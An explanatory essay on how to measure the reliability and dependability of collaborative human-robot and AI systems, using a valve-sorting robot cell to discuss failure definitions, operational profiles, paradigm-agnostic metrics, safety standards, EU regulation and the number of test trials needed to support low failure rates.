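# Measuring the reliability and dependability of collaborative AI systems before open-world deployment

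## Collaborative systems, dependability and the open world

In a collaborative intelligence system, people and AI, or several AI-driven machines, depend on each other to reach a goal. These systems are used in factories, vehicles, hospitals and control rooms. Before one goes into service, somebody has to judge whether it will work well and safely enough outside the place where its builders tested it. Measures of reliability and dependability are meant to provide evidence for that judgement.

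A robot arm and a worker rebuilding valves at one bench are a small example of a collaborative system. *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) describes cells of this kind that researchers set up at HUN-REN SZTAKI in Hungary and at the University of Oslo. The worker takes a ball valve apart by hand and leaves the pieces anywhere in the shared workspace, where the arm sorts them. During reassembly, the arm supplies the worker with new parts. A control unit detects valve parts and human hands in video from a camera, and it stops or slows the arm if a hand enters the shared workspace.

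Before moving this cell into a repair shop, the builders would need to know how often the camera software misses a hand and how often workers reach in. They would also need to know how fast the arm stops when a video frame arrives late, how workers behave once they learn that the arm usually stops for them, and what happens when a second person leans across the bench. The chance that a shift passes without an injury or a spoiled valve depends on all of these facts about the components, the workers and the shop.

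### Two senses of collaborative intelligence

Most writers use "collaborative AI" to mean people working with AI. Ramos, Gianini and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, require that the human and the machine intelligence be interdependent and interact to achieve a goal, which excludes cases where each pursues the same goal separately. They group collaborations by who helps whom. A machine assists a person by monitoring the person and the task, by adding physical strength as an exoskeleton does, or by working alongside the person, as a valve-sorting robot arm does. A person assists a machine by labelling data, by demonstrating a task or stepping in to correct it, or by checking that the machine's behaviour and explanations make sense. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) defines collaboration more loosely, in managerial terms, as an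 organisational pattern in which people and AI act as interactive partners in making decisions and creating value.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that no single definition of collaborative AI systems is generally accepted, although the fields that study them agree that people and AI should contribute different strengths. Definitions of human-AI teaming require interdependence and complementary abilities, but *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) found that some of the teams in published experiments fit those requirements poorly. This affects measurement, because testing the tool may be enough when a person merely uses it, but testing either side alone misses the interaction when each side's next move depends on the other's last one.

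Engineers of vehicles, drones and warehouse robots use the same phrase for machines that pool what they sense. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *General Collaborative Intelligence*, describe agents that exchange compact summaries of their sensor data and merge them into a shared model of the world, so that a car could, for instance, take account of a pedestrian hidden from its own cameras by a parked lorry. Pooling can also make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues list four situations in which each machine should fall back on its own sensors:

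- the shared data arrive too late for the decision, as in emergency braking on a highway;
- all the machines have the same blind spot, so that their agreement reinforces a mistake;
- a faulty or compromised member feeds in bad data faster than the group can reject it;
- the communication costs more than the information is worth.

### Reliability, dependability and the path to a failure

The basic vocabulary for systems that rely on one another comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They first define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". Their second definition gives a criterion, which is that a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct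 service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system improperly, for example by changing the valve cell's stopping rule without authority. Maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification.

Reliability is the attribute that engineers most readily quantify. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American National Standards Institute's definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free software operation for a specified period in a specified environment. For a system that performs separate tasks, the period can be replaced by a number of tasks. A reliability figure has no definite meaning without a stated environment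 and period.

A system can be reliable without being safe. A valve cell might produce valves for months and then break somebody's wrist. A cell can also be safe but unreliable, for example if it halts whenever a shadow crosses the bench. Dependability as a whole is harder to quantify. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no consensus on its measures had yet emerged, and they listed unified measures among the aims of future work.

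Their account of how systems go wrong links faults, errors and failures. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. In the valve cell, the fault might be that the developers trained the hand detector only on pictures of bare hands. It lies dormant as long as everybody works bare-handed. When a worker puts on grey gloves and the control unit records "no hand" while a hand is there, that record is an error. It may not lead to a failure, since the worker may pull back before the arm moves, and many errors never show outside the system. The cell fails if the arm carries on at full speed towards the gloved hand.

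The same chain applies at every level of a system. When the detector misses a hand and reports "no hand", it has failed, because its only service is to find hands. For the motion controller that receives the message, the wrong report is an external fault. A count of detector failures therefore differs from a count of cell failures, and converting one into the other requires knowing what the rest of the cell does after a miss.

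The worker belongs in the chain too, because Avižienis and colleagues count people's wrong actions and omissions as faults, including those of an operator who departs from procedure to deal with something unforeseen. How such a mistake is counted depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The worker is part of the environment if the boundary encloses only the arm and its software, but a component of the system if it encloses the whole cell. In the second case, the worker's mistakes count against the system and successful interventions count in its favour. Ramos and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a disaster that resulted from poor integration between people and automation.

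A human component also varies more than a motor does. In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), ten participants assembled gearboxes while a robot arm delivered and handed over components, and they reported a heavier workload as the task became more complex. Robot safety standards have meanwhile moved towards a wider system boundary. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots, explicitly covers the robot's application and cell, including the parts, intended use and safeguards, all of which the 2011 edition left implicit.

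Some sources order these three terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows another standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error is an erroneous state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault. Two teams using different definitions may each report a dozen faults but have counted different things.

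### AI paradigms, operational profiles and the open world

An AI paradigm is the kind of method a system uses. Ramos and colleagues distinguish seven: logic-based, knowledge-based, probabilistic, machine-learning, neuro-symbolic (a mixture of symbolic and learned models), search and optimisation, and embodied, where an agent learns through a real or simulated body. A system often uses several. For example, a robot cell in their sample tracks people with a neural network and sets the arm's speed with fuzzy rules, which work on graded categories such as low, medium and high risk. A paradigm-agnostic metric is one that an assessor can compute and compare across systems whatever methods they use, such as the share of intrusions at which the arm failed to stop. A neural network's confidence score doesn't qualify, because a purely rule-based detector may produce no comparable score.

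How often a system fails also depends on what people ask of it. An operational profile records how often each kind of situation, user and input occurs in real use. In software reliability engineering, Musa (1999) defined it as the complete set of a system's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his telephony example, processing a fax call has a probability of 0.15. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, shows how to use the profile to calculate the probability of dangerous failure on demand. It is the sum of the probabilities, in real use, of all the demands on which the system fails dangerously.

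The same sum works for classes of demand, with each class's failure rate replacing the 1 or 0. Suppose the hand detector misses one bare hand in 10,000 and one gloved hand in 100. It then misses about 2 hands in 10,000 in a shop where workers wear gloves for 1% of their reaches, and about 50 in 10,000 in a shop where they wear gloves half the time.

Counting faults misleads for the same reason. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each became active roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

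Builders seldom know the profile in advance. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put cameras into two working cells at two companies and recorded over several shifts where people stood and walked. In these cells a laser scanner stops the arm when somebody enters a protective field around it. The radius R of that field has to satisfy

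R ≥ vt + w(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

where v is the arm's speed, t the reaction time of the safety equipment, w the person's walking speed (which the relevant standard sets at 1.6 metres per second), a the rate at which the arm can brake, and C an allowance for scanner error and for the part of a body that crosses the edge before detection. The terms add up how far the arm moves before it begins to brake, how far the person walks until the arm stands still, and how far the arm travels while braking.

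The inequality does not account for how often people come near the cell, although the number of stops depends on it. A large field lets the arm move fast, but passers-by who have no business with the cell also enter it, and each of them halts the work. Bajrami and colleagues point out that nobody knows the amount of this traffic when a cell is commissioned, and it differed noticeably between their two cells. For one of them, the recordings supported cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both. Two cells are too few for general figures, but the results suggest that the best setting for one cell does not carry over to another.

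Anyone who tests a system against a profile of known situations still assumes that the profile covers every situation the system will meet. In a closed world this is true, because the designers can list every situation and test each one. A test cell, with its fixed bench, fixed lighting and briefed participants, comes close to a closed world. In an open world, situations arise that the designers did not list or test. Avižienis and colleagues treat an omission in the description of the use environment as a fault in its own right. People may notice such a gap only after something has gone wrong. If 1% of a cell's tasks fall outside the profile, and nobody knows how the cell handles them, perfect results on the other 99% cannot by themselves support a claim that the cell fails on fewer than one task in 100.

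### The 2024 review and the missing measures

Ramos and colleagues surveyed how researchers had built and checked such systems. They searched five databases for work published from 2006 to 2023 in highly ranked journals and conferences, excluded articles unrelated to industrial applications or safety-critical industries, and ended with 91. The earliest dates from 2014, and most appeared in 2019 or later. Machines that help people with manufacturing tasks made up the largest group, and machine learning was the most common paradigm. In at most three articles, a person helped the machine after it had gone into service, although human oversight of a working system depends on such help.

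Most of the articles dealt with a single component of a larger system. One group, for example, used a worker's gaze to help a robot find the object that a spoken or written instruction referred to, and accuracy on the test set rose from 26% to 65%. That figure doesn't measure how often the worker would end up with the right part. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) is a later and stronger example of this focus on one component. It presents a safety monitor for collaborative assembly with a proof of correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and demonstrates it on seven fixed states of the cell. The proof establishes which action follows from a given state, but not whether the sensors report the true state, so the worker in grey gloves would still be at risk.

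The researchers in the sample tested their methods in simulation, on standard test sets or in laboratory experiments, and only a minority went on to test them in several real settings. The setting can greatly affect the results. For example, one driver-assistance system cut the variance of drivers' speed errors by 53% in simulated driving but by 20% in a real vehicle. The researchers rarely assessed the quality of their training and test data, or how well those data represented real use. Those who raised the subject asked for more diverse data.

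The results are also reported in different measures. The gaze system was measured by accuracy, the speed system by variance, a collision-warning system by a 94.28% increase in driver safety, and a predictor of operator error by "relaxed" accuracies above 80%. A buyer could not tell from these numbers which system is the most dependable. Ramos and colleagues concluded that the field needs general guidelines, with "comprehensive paradigm-agnostic metrics and specific procedures", to ensure that the whole system is reliable and dependable before it enters open-world settings. They suggested grouping the procedures by task.

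They describe the 91 articles as only a sample of the relevant literature, and they deliberately focused on industrial and safety-critical work. The sample supports the claim that general measures were missing from that body of work, but not the stronger claim that none existed anywhere. It also ends in 2023, before today's language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

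Work on those agents has since run into the same difficulties. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts breakdowns between people and agents into 12 failure modes, including undetected failures and failed interventions or handoffs. Independent raters applied these two labels consistently, with scores of 0.80 and 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Both modes occur in the interaction between person and machine, so testing one component would not find them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the operational profile to teams of agents. Its method estimates how often the whole workflow fails from three inputs, none of them specific to language models: each agent's test outcomes, a usage log or declared profile, and the rule that combines the agents' outputs.

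## Why few measures apply to every kind of AI

Researchers who build AI systems usually measure what their own method produces. Someone who writes formal proofs counts proved properties, and someone who trains neural networks counts correct labels. These measures work within one field, but a buyer choosing between methods has no common number to compare. In the valve cell, for example, engineers could use at least four kinds of AI for the most pressing task, stopping the arm before it touches a person.

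### One task solved in four ways

The simplest design is a verified rule, for example that the arm must stand still whenever a scanner detects anything inside the protective field. Engineers write the rule in a formal language and prove that the control program satisfies it in every state of their model of the cell. They report proof coverage, the share of the safety requirements they have proved. With full coverage, no state in the model lets the arm move while the scanner detects a person, but the arm can still hit someone the scanner misses.

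A probabilistic motion model instead predicts where the worker's hand will be in, say, half a second, and stops the arm if a collision is too likely. Its builders test it on recorded movements. For each movement i, they take the probability density p that the model gave to the place xᵢ where the hand actually went. The predictive log-likelihood is the average

L = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

over all N movements, and a higher value means better predictions. However, L depends on the unit of length. If the builders measure positions on the bench in centimetres instead of metres, every density falls by a factor of 10,000 and L falls by about 9.2, although the model hasn't changed. Rare movements also count for little. Suppose a worker lunges for a falling part and the model gave that movement a density a million times too low. In an average over 10,000 movements, this mistake lowers L by only 0.0014.

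A trained neural network classifies each video frame as "hand" or "no hand", and its builders report its accuracy, the share of labelled frames it gets right. Suppose it misses one hand frame in 1,000, at 30 frames a second. For the same accuracy, the consequences depend on whether the misses are scattered or clustered. If they occur singly, the next frame corrects each one about 33 milliseconds later and the robot arm stops almost on time. If the network cannot recognise grey gloves, the misses may all fall within the same reaches, and one reach in 1,000 then goes unnoticed from beginning to end.

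A learned control policy turns camera images and joint positions directly into motor commands. It learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, a score that the designers define. They might award one point for each finished valve and deduct 100 points for each contact with a person. A policy that averages 20 points a shift might finish 20 valves each shift and touch nobody, or finish 120 valves and hit one person.

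Nobody can rank a coverage of 100%, a log-likelihood of −1.3, an accuracy of 99.9% and a reward of 20, because they are averages over different things: requirements, movements, frames and shifts, respectively. To convert any of the first three into contacts per shift, an assessor would also need facts about the sensors, the brakes and the worker. The reward includes contacts but mixes them with output.

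The robot studies reviewed in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* are just as varied. One team had a robot draw letters in the air beside a moving human arm and reported that none of the letters required a safety stop. Another used workers' brain activity to detect emergencies and reported that a 250-millisecond window was enough. A third trained a driving system through a human driver's interventions and counted road departures and collisions, which researchers using any other method could also count.

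### Five measures of one neural network

The choice of measure remains difficult even within a single AI paradigm. Corso (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, summarises a study in which he and four colleagues scored more than 500 image-recognition models on five properties. For a hand detector, the five would be:

- in-distribution performance, or accuracy on data like the training data, such as bare hands under the usual lamps;
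- distribution-shift robustness, or accuracy on slightly different data, such as the same hands in evening light;
- out-of-distribution detection, or the ability to flag input unlike anything in the training data, such as a hand inside a welding gauntlet;
- calibration, or the agreement between the detector's stated confidence and how often it is right;
- adversarial robustness, or accuracy on images that somebody has altered to deceive it.

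The models identified animal species, cancer in medical images and land use in satellite pictures. The researchers varied the training data, model design and training procedure. Almost every change improved only one property. For instance, adding edited copies of the training images made models more robust to small shifts but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to flag unfamiliar input. Across the models, the five scores correlated very little with one another.

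The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which funded the study, concluded more broadly that improving reliability metrics may not improve reliability. If a gain on one measured property rarely carries over to another, it may not carry over to unmeasured properties either, including performance in real use. This conclusion is an inference, because the study did not track any model after deployment.

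One exception was that models trained first on large general image collections and then on examples of the task scored over 10% higher on a weighted average of the five properties than models trained from scratch. Combining several different models also helped. A change that improves several measured properties may also improve unmeasured ones. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer one property from another. The gap between properties is probably wider for a collaborative system, since none of these models controlled a robot arm or worked beside a person.

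### What a common measure needs

A measure that applies to all four stopping systems can use only what they have in common. Each controls an arm that moves near a person, but their internal states and outputs differ.

The measure therefore starts from a failure of the whole cell that can be seen from outside, in this case any contact between the moving arm and a person. An assessor can record contacts with separate cameras or force sensors, without knowing what method controls the arm. Assessors have to define contact before the test, or one team will count a light brush against a sleeve and another will not. Counting one type of event is rarely enough, because an arm that never moves would record no contacts. The assessor should also count needless stops and report them separately, so that high output cannot offset a contact as it can in the policy's reward.

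The measure also needs a unit of exposure. Two contacts in 10,000 reaches amount to one contact in 100 hours if workers reach in 50 times an hour, and one in 1,000 hours if they reach in five times an hour. Either unit works, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have to assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour to convert a target for self-driving cars from deaths per mile to deaths per hour.

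The rate also depends on the operational profile, as the example of the gloves showed. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw their tests at random from an accurate profile, and that using a system "randomly" does not do this. An engineer who waves a hand at the arm in every way that comes to mind will try many strange movements and too few of the tired, hurried ones common at the end of a shift. Testers also need a correct test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test passed. If the oracle relies on the cell's own camera, it will miss the same gloved hands that the detector misses.

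Finally, the measure has to include the person. Workers pull back when they see a slow arm coming, and they reach in more boldly once they trust it to stop. A test with a dummy hand on a rail records neither behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many failures of complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components that all work as specified. They add that engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. In the valve cell, every component might meet its specification while a worker learns to lean past the edge of the camera's view to save a few seconds.

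A complete statement might be "at most one contact per 10,000 reaches, among trained workers who have used the cell for a month and wear gloves for a tenth of their reaches". This means the same thing for all four designs.

Such a measure has two drawbacks. First, it doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Three contacts in 10,000 reaches might come from an undetected glove, a delayed message or a worn brake, so engineers who want to repair the cell still need measures of its components. Second, it takes many trials, because contacts are rare in any acceptable cell, and the assessor may have to start again after a software update or a change in the shop.

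### How certification has managed without one

Certifiers have approved machines for decades without a common measure, starting instead from the hazards. ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, requires designers to remove hazards through design where they can, add safeguards against those that remain, and warn users about any risk that is left.

Engineers apply functional safety standards to the electronics that operate the safeguards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Under both, engineers calculate the probability per hour of a dangerous failure caused by random hardware faults, such as a sticking relay. They combine manufacturers' estimates of how often parts fail and account for duplicate channels and self-tests. ISO 13849 sorts the results into performance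 levels from a to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Performance level d and safety integrity level 2 both correspond to a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rates to combine. A programming fault causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The standards therefore mostly prescribe how to specify, write, review and test the program, with stricter methods for higher levels. An assessor who accepts software at level 2 has checked how people developed it and infers that it will seldom fail.

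Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to justify that inference. An assessor who is 95% confident that the process has worked puts the chance that the system still contains faults at 5%. Testing then has to address only that 5% chance, which takes far fewer hours than testing a system about which nothing is known. But the confidence comes from a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its inner workings in enough detail. Careful development therefore supports a much weaker inference for a neural network than for an ordinary program.

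Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards. In the valve cell, a laser scanner could cut the arm's power regardless of the neural network's output. This works if a simple sensor can detect the danger. But the workers in this cell are supposed to reach into the shared workspace, and a guard that has to distinguish a hand from a valve body may itself need machine learning. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection that work in different ways, so that the layers are less likely to fail together.

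The hourly probability also leaves out failures that occur without a broken part, such as a detector overlooking grey gloves. These failures matter a great deal for AI. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards, which arise because the intended function is inadequate. UL 4600 covers fully autonomous vehicles and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

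A safety case is a type of assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as consisting of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the valve cell, the top claim might be that the arm will injure a worker no more than once in a stated number of hours. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the camera detects hands in all the lighting the shop uses, and that the arm stops within a set time after a detection. The evidence for each could be a test, a proof or a maintenance record. The argument has to show why the narrower claims together establish the top one.

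Analysts identify the claims a case needs by looking systematically for hazards. In HAZOP, an established method, they ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Considering a late "hand" message leads to a claim about delays, and considering an absent one leads to a claim about missed hands. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may require new questions, such as whether an output is a lie.

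Assurance cases can accommodate every AI paradigm. Proof coverage can support a claim about the control program while frame accuracy supports a claim about the camera, and nobody has to convert one measure into the other. This flexibility also makes the cases hard to compare, because two manufacturers may divide up the problem differently and rely on different evidence.

### Robot standards and European law in late 2026

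The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 sets a default performance level for each safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2011 edition required level d for safety-related control functions in general. The default is now d for the protective stop, which halts the robot arm when a safeguard detects somebody, and c for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

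The revision also limits the force and pressure of contacts between a robot and a person. It distinguishes contacts that clamp a body part, such as a hand against the bench, from contacts that only push it away. A force sensor gives the same reading whatever method controls the arm, so a contact above the limit would be a good failure event for a paradigm-agnostic metric. The limits don't show how often workers in a particular shop will suffer such contacts. Very weak robots have their own class, and their controls usually need only level b. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard specifies a test of the maximum force for this class. Measuring a robot's force therefore reduces how much anyone has to prove about its controls.

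The law that applies to such cells in the European Union is changing. As of early December 2026, the main dates are:

- 7 September 2026: the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new ISO 10218 to the harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. Authorities now presume that a robot cell built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.
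- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, and the directive's list of standards lapses.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to the uses listed in its Annex III, which include biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Corresponding requirements for machinery must apply by the same day.

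Manufacturers will need a new list of standards in January. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission is preparing one, which is expected before the end of 2026 and should contain most of the standards on the old list.

The two later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026, and gives the late arrival of standards as one reason. It also takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the manufacturer of a machine with an AI system that, for example, detects people should need only one conformity assessment instead of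 two. In August 2026 there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until such standards exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. After the collision, no record shows the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A count of collisions would include this one but would not show its cause either, so an outcome measure needs good records alongside it.

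Even when all these rules apply, they will not provide a common measure. *Article 15* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics for their own systems, so the makers of the four stopping systems could each declare different metrics. The Commission encourages others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

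Some of the law also sorts products by the kind of AI they use. Under the Machinery Regulation, an independent certifier must examine every product in Part A of Annex I, which includes safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's machinery experts confirm that manufacturers can certify their own Part B products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A detector that triggers a safety stop and keeps learning would therefore need an independent certifier, while a fixed rule that triggers the same stop might not.

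The AI Act now has a similar scheme for certifiers. The European Union added a list of codes in July that gives symbolic AI one code and machine learning separate codes for structured data, signals, text, images and systems that learn from their environment. Machinery no longer falls under this scheme, but if it did, the verified rule, the neural network and the learned policy would probably each have a different code. Dividing the codes this way makes sense for expertise, since a specialist in proofs may be a poor judge of training images, but it doesn't help the buyer compare the results.

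### Measures grouped by task

Ramos and colleagues suggest grouping by task because many kinds of AI can solve the same problem, and it is often unclear in advance which will suit it best. They recommend procedures that depend on the type of data and the expected output rather than on the model, and offer their own grouping of collaborative tasks as a basis.

The proposal works well for interchangeable parts. For example, one hand detector might be a neural network and another might use handwritten rules about shape and colour. Both take the same video and produce the same kind of output, so an assessor can run them on the same recordings and compare how many reaches each one misses.

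If assessors sort the four stopping systems by data type and output, each system ends up in its own group with its own procedure, and the buyer again has four numbers that can't be compared. The verified rule takes scanner readings and returns "stop" or "go". The motion model takes tracked positions and returns probabilities, the neural network takes video and returns labels, and the learned policy takes images and joint positions and returns motor commands.

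Defining the expected output for the whole cell can repair this. The expected output is then that the arm does its work and touches nobody, which puts all four systems in one group. The measure becomes the rate of contacts per reach, regardless of the type of data. It still depends on the task, which determines what counts as a failure and as an exposure. For a clinician reviewing an agent's audit, the failure might be an error that both of them overlook, and the exposure would be one audited record. A paradigm-agnostic metric can therefore be specific to a task, which is a more modest aim than one number for all collaborative systems.

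Grouping by task would also let assessors agree on the situations that every test must include. Ramos and colleagues found that most research on recognising the movements of people working beside robots dealt with one person at a time and with the upper limbs. A shared test procedure for systems that stop the robot could require a second person at the bench and somebody kneeling to pick up a dropped part.

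They also suggest measuring each model's uncertainty and passing it through the system, so that engineers can see how an early mistake affects the final decision. In the valve cell, the detector might report a hand with 60% confidence, and the controller would slow the arm instead of choosing between full speed and a stop. This would help connect component measures with the cell's behaviour. But it depends on every part supplying a usable estimate of its uncertainty, and a simple rule may not have one.

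### Whether dependability should have a number

Some specialists think the search for a single measure is misguided. CSET concludes that a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability "would be mistaken", because a system that adapts well to a new environment may still be easy to deceive. Regulators should instead decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use. Assurance cases support a similar view, because they treat dependability as the conclusion of an argument and test results as only part of the evidence. For example, one robot cell may be safe because its arm is too weak to hurt anyone, and another because a scanner guards a powerful arm. A regulator needs to examine those reasons, which a single score would not show.

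These are good objections to relying on a number alone, but an argument about dependability must still support a claim, and for Bloomfield and Rushby that claim is quantitative. They define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, and grade it by the failure rate it can support, from about one in a thousand for weak assurance to one in a billion for strong assurance. If one manufacturer argues for at most one injury in a million hours and another for at most one missed hand in a million reaches, a buyer cannot compare the two cases, even if both arguments are sound. The manufacturers can use different arguments, but their top claims need the same failure event, unit of exposure and operational profile.

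The argument is still needed to explain why the rate should hold in another shop or after the next software update, because a count of contacts describes only the conditions of the test. CSET's objection applies mainly to a universal test for AI models. It is weaker against counting contacts in one kind of cell, where poor light, a late message and a deliberately altered image can all lead to contact. The count will reflect each of these causes as long as the operational profile includes it.

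## How many trials are needed to show a low failure rate

The strength of the evidence from a count of contacts between the robot arm and workers depends mainly on how many reaches the assessor has watched. The number needed is manageable for a modest claim about the contact rate but impossibly large for the most demanding ones.

### The failure-free test

Suppose the valve cell has a probability p of a contact at each reach, and the outcome of one reach has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one reach without a contact is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the assessor sees n reaches and no contact, a value of p that makes such a clean run very unlikely is hard to believe. By convention, assessors exclude p at 95% confidence if

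(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials, and excluding 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Supporting a claim of at most one contact in 10,000 reaches takes 29,956 reaches without a contact. At 50 reaches an hour, that is about 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour shifts.

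Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

Good systems can also fail this test. A cell with a contact rate of 1 in 1,000 reaches, a tenth of the required maximum of 1 in 100, has a 26% chance of at least one contact in 299 reaches. To have a 90% chance of passing, a cell needs a contact rate of about 1 in 2,800.

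After one failure, the assessor has to ask how likely a result of *at most* one failure would have been. The condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and n rises to about 4.74/p. Excluding 1 in 100 now takes 473 trials instead of 299. Each further failure adds to the bill:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to exclude 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on the rate after 2,995 trials |
|---|---|---|
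| 0 | 2,995 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 2.6 in 1,000 |

The assessor has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 473. A cell with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 7.6% chance of passing this two-stage procedure, so the team can no longer claim 95% confidence.

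A count of failures can also mislead if it mixes different kinds. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", even an assessor who tried to use it cautiously might reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so to tell the two kinds apart, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

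### Mean time between failures

For a system that runs continuously, engineers often count hours instead of trials. The mean time between failures is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If the failure rate is constant and the mean is θ hours, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−t/θ). A system with a mean of 1,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running 1,000 hours without a failure. As in the earlier failure-free test, setting this chance to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3θ, so showing a mean of at least 1,000 hours with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a failure.

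*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes this measure for AI and applies its framework to service-status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status data record outages well, but a service that was always available and often wrong could still have a long mean time between recorded failures, so the definition of failure matters as much here as it does in the valve cell.

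Builders can lengthen the mean time to failure by repairing each fault they find, but the gains shrink. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

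### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to show by testing alone that the most critical systems are reliable enough. In its example, a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. On average, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one.

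Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could reach this level in 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would be no faster than normal operation. Tests of a collaborative system are also hard to speed up because they involve human workers, who can't work much faster than normal.

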